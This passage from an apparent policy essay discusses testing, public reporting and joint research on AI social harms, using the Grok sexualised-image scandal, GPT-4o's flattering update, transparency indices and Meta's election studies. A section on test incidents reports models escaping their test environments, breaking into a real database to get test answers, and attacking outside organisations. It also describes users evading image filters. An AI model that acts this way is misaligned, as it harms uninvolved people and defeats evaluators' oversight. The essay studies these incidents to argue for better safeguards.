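The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is different because the danger was much easier to foresee. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives a timeline. Grok could make images from August 2024. From spring 2025, users of the social network X could ask the @Grok account in public threads to make pictures, and soon afterwards to edit them. A new model in July preserved people's faces better. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people.

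Within days, users were turning ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the exact number.

The companies told the commissioner about earlier privacy impact assessments, which are written studies of how a product might affect people's privacy. They also had content policies and filters, and X said it had carried out a security assessment when it integrated Grok. The commissioner's account of these precautions includes no testing of the image editor by outside experts before release. Such testing may still have happened, but the companies had every reason to mention it.

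The privacy assessments had large gaps. X's assessment covered Aurora, the image model from December 2024, and X did not update it to include the newer model until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI's assessment covered Grok in general but not the @Grok account. The company argued that the account needed no separate study because it only combined two things Grok could already do, making content and posting it. The commissioner disagreed, because a picture in a public thread does far more harm than one that stays in a private chat. The fault came from joining two existing functions, and someone could have found it on paper.

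xAI had even written down the danger. Its assessment mentioned that people could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. To reduce the risk, it relied on its safeguards and on a limit on how much people could ask without logging in, and it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk. It did not consider what would happen if large numbers of logged-in users tried.

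X and xAI said that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the filters with innocent-sounding words. That fairly describes many of the users, but red teams do the same thing. Members of the public found the weakness within days, so a panel with two weeks and a few volunteers' photographs would very probably have found it too.

The European Union requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, which gave regulators another opportunity to ask questions. X had produced three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. A company that decides which of its products to assess can leave out the dangerous one. One of X's reports also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

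The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* explains that one question is whether X submitted a risk assessment for Grok before adding it to the platform. In the United States, AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November, alleging that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot.

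The Grok case is therefore strong evidence that people can find serious social harms before release, but it gives much less reason to expect the developer to act on them. The Canadian commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, although they added more safeguards and agreed to outside audits. They might also have refused an advisory panel's recommendation in December.

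### The price of waiting

Delaying a release costs money and keeps useful tools from people who want them. If a translation tool comes out a month late, a patient who needs it to understand a doctor goes without it for that month. Developers also worry that a rival will launch first, but this is less of a problem if the rival has to wait for a panel too.

In the Grok case, delaying the release seems a small burden. The commissioner concluded that the companies could have offered a safer image editor at a comparable cost. They also took more than ten days after starting their crisis procedure to introduce the main technical restrictions, so they spent that time on the problem anyway, while the pictures were spreading.

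Delaying a release for testing reduces the developer's revenue, but the loss of privacy from releasing too early falls on the people in the photographs. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore test too little, even if it calculates them correctly. This is the best argument for giving someone outside the company a say in the release date.

Requiring a panel's approval for every change would be a mistake, however. OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's instructions on a Sunday night. If it had needed approval first, millions of people would have used the flattering version for longer. A sensible rule would let developers make urgent repairs or return to an earlier tested version immediately, and have the panel check the result afterwards.

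Small developers have a more serious complaint, which is that they may be unable to afford testing. A $200,000 test would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could bankrupt a company with five employees. It would be better to base exemptions on how many people a tool can affect and what it does than on the size of the firm, because money and staff are poor guides to the harm a tool can do. Vergnolle notes that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. A small company whose app edits photographs of strangers needs more testing than a large one whose tool tidies spreadsheets, and a common fund could help the small company pay for it.

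A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published. OpenAI needed about a day to return its users to the old GPT-4o, but if people had downloaded the flattering version, some would still be using it. That justifies longer testing before weights are published, even though the researchers and small firms that depend on open models would have to wait longer for them.

### When the test itself does damage

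Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had attacked a real company, Hugging Face. National Law Review's *AI Models Were Asked To Solve The Test* (2026) describes how the models left their closed test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that contained the test answers. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour independently.

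A week after that disclosure, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. To see what a real attacker might achieve, the institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the institute had authorised attacks only on a simulated network, but had not told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the internet. The institute considers this lack of explicit instructions a possible contributing cause.

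Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, in three incidents, in which its models had reached outside systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that the models had internet access even though the test instructions said they did not. Anthropic blamed a failure in how it ran the tests rather than the models' aims. The mix-up is still worrying because a model may mistake a real computer for part of a test and attack it. Researchers usually fear that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

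Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That is rare, but evaluators run thousands of simulations before a single release, and one run can be enough to harm someone who never agreed to take part. These incidents count against testing, and they are a reason to isolate tests better and to check the isolation before each one. Stopping altogether would be a poor response, because a model that attacks outsiders during a supervised test might do the same when a customer uses it.

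A panel looking for social harms can avoid most of this danger, because it rarely needs an agent with hacking tools and an open internet connection. But its tests carry other risks. If it tests whether a chatbot gives out private addresses, it should use volunteers' addresses, so that a failure doesn't expose a stranger. A sexualised picture of a real woman wrongs her even if only testers see it. Making sexualised images of children may be a crime even in a test, so the panel would need legal permission or would have to test the filters without producing such images.

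### Releasing a tool in stages

Defenders of testing can accept most of these objections and reply that developers can release a model in stages. Uuk and colleagues, whose survey of experts included staged release among its 27 measures, describe it as starting with few users and few applications, then adding more as the developer gains confidence from monitoring. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would first offer the model through its own servers, where the developer can still withdraw it.

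Releasing a tool to a small share of users first helps with harms that only appear in real use. It would have reduced the damage from Grok, but if xAI had given image editing to 1% of users, and they had behaved like everyone else, they would still have made about 30,000 sexualised images in the same eleven days. A panel test with volunteers' photographs could have found the fault before it affected anyone who had not agreed to take part.

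How well staged release works also depends on what the developer measures. OpenAI first tried its update on a small group of users, and they liked it. But people enjoy being flattered, so their ratings were a bad guide to whether the model was flattering them. Ratings would have been even less useful for Grok, because the people harmed were mostly not the people using the tool. A user who has made a fake nude image of a classmate may well rate the tool highly. At each stage, someone has to look for harm to people outside the trial. Before the rollout begins, the panel should decide what result would stop it.

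The other reply is to keep testing after release. OpenAI saw within two days of monitoring that its update had gone wrong, and its staff could then run the new tests for flattery on every later version. A panel could rerun its tests after important updates and add new tests when people find new uses for the tool. This would catch a problem like the one with @Grok, where each change looked like a small addition to an existing feature.

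After the scandal, X and xAI promised quarterly reports and independent audits of Grok's safeguards, with evidence of how well the safeguards work, until the problem is fully resolved. But as the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) pointed out, Canadian law does not let him issue orders, so he can monitor the companies' progress but cannot make them keep the promise.

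## Regular public reporting of abilities and limitations

X and xAI promised quarterly reports on Grok's safeguards, but these could contain test results or only reassurance. A parent would need test results to know whether Grok still turns children's photographs into sexualised images. Public reports are meant for people like that parent, who have to rely on what the developer publishes.

### What a useful report contains

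Readers mainly need to know whether a finding applies to the tool in front of them and how far to trust it. A useful report therefore gives:

- the exact version tested, with its instructions and filters, and how users reach it
- the uses the developer intends and those it advises against
- the method and result of each test, with the number of trials and the uncertainty
- known faults, including those the developer has decided not to repair
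- harms, languages and groups of people that nobody tested for
- who did the testing, who paid them, what access they had and who could change their text
- what has changed since the last report

A report can state the terms of testing in a few sentences. In its summary of its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) said that it worked unpaid and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could then edit. It based the assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. These details let readers see how much of the evidence came from the company.

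Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company vetoes a review, readers never see it or any disclosure it contained. Developers should therefore also list any outside reviews they have blocked.

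Suppose a panel has tested the writing assistant with the biased references. A bad entry in the developer's report might read:

> We worked with leading experts to test the assistant for bias in many situations. It performed strongly and did better than our previous version. We will continue to invest in fairness.

All of this could be true of an assistant that marks down every Nigerian applicant, as long as the previous version marked them down more. A good entry would be longer:

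> The panel tested version 3.2 on the website, with its normal instructions and filters, from 2 to 13 November. It requested 2,000 pairs of job references. The requests in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typically white British in one and Nigerian in the other. Graders who could not see the names preferred the reference for the white British name in 320 pairs and the one for the Nigerian name in 200. They saw no difference in 1,480. The gap is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 3.8 to 8.2), down from 11 points in version 3.1. The developer has not found the cause and advises employers to rewrite these references before sending them. The panel did not test other groups of names, other languages or the API. An industry fund paid the panel. The developer could point out errors but not change the findings.

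Readers can check the uncertainty themselves. If graders preferred one kind of name in b pairs and the other in c pairs, out of n pairs, then:

gap = (b − c) / n = (320 − 200) / 2,000 = 6%

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(520 − 7.2) / 2,000 ≈ 1.1%

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap. It does not include zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so the panel should use different names and jobs in each pair.

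Fifty entries like this would make a report of about 8,000 words, which few people would read. A one-page summary could serve most users, with the full entries available to employers, journalists and the next panel.

### When to publish

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, which is when customers are deciding whether to use it. But the card doesn't cover later changes, such as Grok's "Edit Image" button or the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It also doesn't cover faults that appear only when millions of people use the tool.

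Reporting on a fixed schedule catches gradual changes and makes reports easier to compare, but it also delays disclosure. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events only up to 15 July. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Social harms can also develop before the next report is due. A quarterly report on Grok might have appeared almost three months after the sexualised images did.

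Reports triggered by serious incidents can be quick, but they depend on someone noticing the incident and judging it serious. A slightly unenthusiastic job reference does not count as an incident, even if an AI assistant writes 100,000 like it. Requiring developers to report every incident they find also gives them a reason to search less thoroughly.

A developer could sensibly combine the three by publishing a full report at release, an update every three months, and a notice within days of a serious incident. It would also correct a published result as soon as a change to the tool made it out of date. Small developers could use a shorter form, since most of the work is in the testing.

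### What governments require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models. The European Union's duties come from the AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice. The Hiroshima reporting framework, named after a process the G7 countries began in 2023, is a way for companies to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct.

| Scheme | What the public gets | What officials get | Status in December 2026 |
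|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; critical incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A safety framework and reports on models, much as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
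| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | A summary of the training content; summaries of safety documents where necessary | A full safety report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Hiroshima framework | Companies' answers to a questionnaire, on an OECD website | Nothing more | Voluntary; open since February 2025 |

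Under the American laws, the public learns little about the four social harms. SB 53 requires developers to state a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, but the risk assessments concern catastrophes, which the law defines much as the federal bills do. Its definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and loss of control, so the images made with Grok would probably not have counted.

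European incident reports can cover breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, which may include laws on discrimination and privacy. These reports go to officials, so a job applicant might never hear of them. The public summary of training content is more useful to authors, but it describes large collections of data and need not list every book.

The Hiroshima questionnaire covers the social harms most directly, with questions about harmful bias, privacy and intellectual property. But companies answer in their own words, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. A company can describe an excellent process for finding bias without reporting how much it found.

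Compulsory reports can be vague too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development.

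SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines could even encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to break. A law that specified what each report must contain, as accounting rules do, would avoid this problem.

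### What developers disclose

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have measured developers' openness since 2023. Their latest paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model; 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its risks; and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, using an AI agent to look for documents they had missed.

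IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI tied for last place with 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, the two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. The index came out in December 2025, the same month xAI added the "Edit Image" button.

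Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

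A company can score highly without testing for the four social harms. Earlier editions had separate questions on unintentional harms, such as bias, and malicious ones, such as disinformation. The 2025 edition combines them into one set of questions about risk. It is more informative about copyright and privacy, because it includes detailed questions about training data, one of the subjects companies disclose least about.

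The index scored models that developers have since replaced, among them OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The documents that the companies published about these three models in 2025 show how differently they treat the social harms:

- OpenAI's system card for o3 reports tests for biased answers and for whether the model would identify people in photographs. It also reports that o3 gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, about twice the rate of the older o1.
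- Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reports tests for discriminatory and political bias. On training data, it describes the rules that the company's web crawler follows, such as respecting websites' instructions to stay away.
- Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 measures how often the model reproduces its training text and checks those passages for personal information.

Reports should include unflattering results like OpenAI's 33%. But each company chose its own tests, so an employer or a novelist cannot use these documents to compare the three models on the harm they care about. A rule that required all developers to run the same short list of tests would fix this, and developers could still add others.

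### Reports as advertising

Critics object that a company reporting on itself will produce an advertisement. There is some evidence for this. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that AI speeds up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

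Anthropic's August report shows how an accurate statement can still be too reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

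The difference mattered because a factor of two was an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk at the time but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

Both cases also show how to address the objection. Outsiders read the reports closely, had access to private evidence and published their disagreement. A panel could do the same for social harms, with less work than repeating the tests, by comparing the developer's draft with the full test results and adding a statement about anything the draft leaves out.

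Competition may also encourage public reporting, although it has not helped much so far. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more open than those selling to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before they buy. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that were scored all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

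### The evidence that Anthropic removed

From August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and could interview staff. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

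Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

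Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial, but it also concerns safety. If very fast AI research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it could increase the danger.

This secrecy makes METR's conclusions hard for readers to check. The evidence that METR could publish includes a combined benchmark score, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa reports that under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1, a barely noticeable change, to 2.9, an alarming one. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR had other evidence to help it choose among them, but it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

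Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might notice something that METR missed. One trustworthy reader might have been enough if the evidence had been clear-cut. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She works at METR but was giving her own views.

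One option might be to send the full version to a legislature in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

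Anthropic's reason would not justify hiding most results on social harms. For example, a rival could not train a better model by learning that version 3.2 writes less warm reference letters for Nigerian applicants.

When a developer removes something, the panel should have at least the rights that METR had. SB 53 adds a useful rule for the documents it requires. Developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years so that an investigator can read it if the justification later proves poor.

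### When a government publishes the report

A government institute can sometimes avoid the developer's veto. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing body, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek makes its weights public, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test the models or publish the results. CAISI also tested for a form of misinformation and found that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

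Governments have their own interests, however. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates", so the report also served as advertising. In 2026, the US government told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #172*. The federal framework for testing models was still unpublished when 28 organisations asked for it that September.

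Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open about its limits. According to Transformer, it admitted that it could not verify GPT-5.5's final configuration. It also admitted that its own instructions may have contributed to its agents' attacks on real organisations. Developers' reports need more admissions like these so that readers know where not to rely on the tests.

### Faults that users find

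Millions of users will find faults that the panel and the developer missed, but most have no good way to report them. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers did not know the systems existed. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between four and about 20 compulsory fields, and people who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a separate form for each.

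FLARE-AI is a single form that can send a report to many recipients. Suppose a charity notices that the writing assistant's references for its Nigerian clients are oddly cool. The form first asks three questions:

- Has the flaw already harmed anyone?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual images of children?

The charity answers yes, no and no, so the form asks about the harm and skips the questions about attackers. (For sexual images of children, the form would instead explain which authorities to contact, because even sending the evidence may be illegal.) Only six fields are required, but the charity can fill in up to 30 and add details such as the tool's version and how the charity accessed it. The form then suggests recipients, such as the developer, other affected companies and public databases of AI incidents. The charity can send the report to any of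 them or just download it.

Individual reports should work well for faults that one person can demonstrate, such as a chatbot giving out a private address. Discrimination is harder to show, because an applicant sees only their own reference and cannot know how warm it would have been under another name. Someone has to collect many reports and notice the pattern. The standard format helps by letting software sort them by tool and type of harm. If 300 people complained about references, the panel could repeat its test with matched names.

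Sending a report does not oblige anyone to act on it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The quarterly update should therefore list each fault that outsiders have reported, with the date, the number of reports and what the developer did about it. If the developer rejected a report, it should give its reason.

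Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments improved the form. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and most of the organisations they consulted were North American or European.

### Could the reports help attackers?

A public list of flaws may help people who want to exploit them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target. FLARE-AI therefore does not store them centrally, and the person reporting a flaw decides who receives the report.

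How much a published fault helps an attacker depends on the harm. Nobody can do much damage by knowing that an assistant describes some applicants less enthusiastically than others. But if a developer publishes a phrase that makes an image editor undress people, thousands could use it within hours. In that case, the developer should publish the failure rate but withhold the phrase at first.

Any agreement to withhold details of a fault also needs a deadline. Without one, a developer could keep the fault secret for years by saying it was still working on a repair. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. A panel could adopt the same period and extend it if the developer showed real progress. Deadlines work badly for models with published weights, because the developer cannot recall them. The panel should still warn the public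 about the fault in such a model, but it may have to withhold the phrase that triggers it indefinitely.

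## Joint research between developers and outside institutions

A panel can establish that version 3.2 of the writing assistant favours applicants with white British names, but it is unlikely to find out why in eight weeks. The bias may have come from the training data, or from human reviewers who rewarded a certain tone. Joint research addresses questions like this, whose answers apply to many tools, and produces tests that later panels can reuse. It can take years, because no launch depends on it. It can also conclude that nobody yet knows how to measure a harm, which helps other researchers but not a developer who has to decide on a release within days.

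### What each side brings

Developers have the training data, the records of what people ask, and the models, including versions they never released. Outside institutions usually know more about the harms. A library can say which editions of a novel are still in copyright, and journalists can check what a chatbot claims about yesterday's vote, as public broadcasters have done on a large scale. A privacy regulator has the legal power to demand documents. An organisation of migrant workers can ask its members how employers responded to their references.

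Outsiders already evaluate AI's social effects in detail without the developer. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven social effects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' work averaged 2.64.

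The real gap is probably smaller, because a developer's report that ignored bias scored zero for it, while outsiders who ignored bias were not counted at all. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each effect. The scores also measure detail rather than quality. Still, the mapping does show that outsiders can study biased answers by themselves. Joint research is most worthwhile for questions they cannot answer alone, such as where the training data came from or what the developer paid the people who labelled it.

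Reuel and colleagues also looked at tests that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research had carried out with developers, but left them out because they concerned other subjects, such as biosecurity.

### Five terms to check

Researchers who distrust a social media company often need that company's own records to study it, as Heiss and Freiling (2026) point out in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*. A nutritionist who distrusts a drinks company, by contrast, can buy the drink and study it. Chatbots fall between these cases because anyone can question one, but only the developer knows what everyone else asked it.

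Dependence on a company can affect results even when nobody cheats. Heiss and Freiling cite a review of research on sugary drinks, obesity and diabetes. Most industry-sponsored studies reported no effect, while nearly all the independent ones found a link. Influence can enter at any stage, so readers of a joint study should check five things:

- **Who chose the question.** A developer may gladly help to study whether its chatbot improves people's spelling, and be less keen to study whether it recites novels.
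- **Whether the researchers registered their plan in advance.** As with a panel's tests, this stops them from trying twenty measures and reporting the one that looks best.
- **Who holds the data.** If only the developer does, nobody else can repeat the calculation.
- **Who pays.**
- **Who can stop publication.**

### Meta's study of the 2020 election

The largest recent test of these terms concerned Facebook and Instagram. In 2020 their owner, now called Meta, began working with Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 more academics. Facebook (2020) promised registered research plans, free papers, anonymised data for others to check and an independent observer.

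Meta paid for the research, but the academics chose the questions and accepted no money for themselves. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over the text.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become more extreme when Facebook mostly shows them posts from their own political side. The experiment included 23,377 consenting users. For three months from 24 September 2020, Facebook showed some of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% in the control group.

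They also saw less abusive language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. But the researchers found no measurable change in any of eight preregistered measures of attitudes and beliefs, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

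In a second experiment, people saw the newest posts first instead of those the algorithm had picked. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69% on Facebook, from 2.6% of the feed, and attitudes again barely changed. In a third, Facebook removed posts that others had reshared. This cut untrustworthy content by 31% but also left people knowing less about the news.

In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2024) had some users leave the platforms altogether. They stayed off for the six weeks before the election, according to Iyer (2025) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People who left participated less in politics, mainly because they participated less online. Those who left Facebook knew less about general news, though they may also have believed less misinformation.

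These results are evidence against the idea that changing the feed would quickly calm American politics. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, and people are probably hardest to persuade during a presidential campaign.

### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the observer for Meta's 2020 US election research partnership and sat through more than 500 hours of meetings. He called the studies trustworthy in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, but said the project was not a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta".

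Meta let the academics switch off features of the feed but not invent new ones that might reduce hostility. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run an analysis on a shared screen, but they never had the raw data on their own computers.

The outside researchers also did not always know what to ask for. Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

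Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they expected these to show the smallest effects. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes Wagner's suspicion that the company wanted the first headlines to suggest that its platforms needed no new rules. The order may also have an innocent explanation, because experiments are quicker to analyse. Meta's Nick Clegg cited the papers as further evidence that its platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected that he had gone too far, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

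In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later identified the most serious problem, which was that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the Facebook feed during the experiments to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views dropped by about 24% around that time. The control group was therefore using a feed with unusually little untrustworthy content. The academics had reported that this normal feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first one.

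If that drop had lasted for the whole experiment, an unaltered feed would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content (0.59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This figure is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods do not quite match. Registration bound only the academics, and the company could keep changing the product they were studying. Chatbots change even more often, so an agreement with a developer should require a dated log of every change to the model, its instructions and its filters.

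### Studying how people use Claude

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups (a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR) study the records of its chatbot, Claude, according to the company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The researchers wrote questions, such as whether Claude had disagreed with the user, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. The software sorted the answers into categories, dropped any category with too few users, and gave the researchers descriptions and totals without showing them any conversations.

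The Stanford group found that in over half the conversations, people handed Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo, most often when they wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or money. This finding is useful to anyone studying misinformation, because a wrong answer about a tenancy does more harm than a wrong answer in a quiz. The other two groups had only early results when Anthropic published its account in August.

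In June, OpenAI (2026) invited economists to propose studies of AI's effects on work, households and businesses, based on approved data about how people use its tools.

| Term | Meta, 2020 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The academics chose; Meta could refuse on set grounds | The outside groups chose; Anthropic chose the groups | Researchers propose; OpenAI favours its own priority questions |
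| Plan | Registered in public | Submitted to Anthropic | Submitted to OpenAI |
| Data | Meta kept the raw data | Anthropic keeps the conversations; the public can download the grouped results | Researchers get approved data under a confidentiality agreement |
| Money | Meta paid for the research but not the academics | Anthropic paid for the analysis of its records | OpenAI pays a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant |
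| Publication | Meta could not block results | Anthropic reviews for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy | Researchers go through OpenAI's review |

Anthropic's terms are better than OpenAI's for researchers with unwelcome findings, since the contracts let them publish those findings. They are weaker than Meta's because the groups did not have to register their plans publicly, and because "confidential information" can be a broad category, as METR discovered when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence from another report.

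Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company picked groups it already knew and trusted. Anthropic withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories because they described ways round its safeguards, and it told the researchers why. It also removed every answer to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. That may have been the right decision, but Oxford could not read the conversations to check.

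A larger weakness of the method is that Claude is judging its own conversations. Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, even in an ordinary conversation. The outside groups had to practise on a public collection of chats that leans towards casual use, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the real records.

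Privacy protection seems to have worked. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one category to a popular piece of open-source software.

None of the three groups set out to study discrimination, copyright, privacy violations or misinformation. The sample would also have been poorly suited to studying discrimination, because it excluded business customers and software that uses Claude through the API, which is probably how many employers would screen applicants. The pilot shows that a developer can open its records to outsiders without exposing its users, but researchers still need to use such access to study these four harms.

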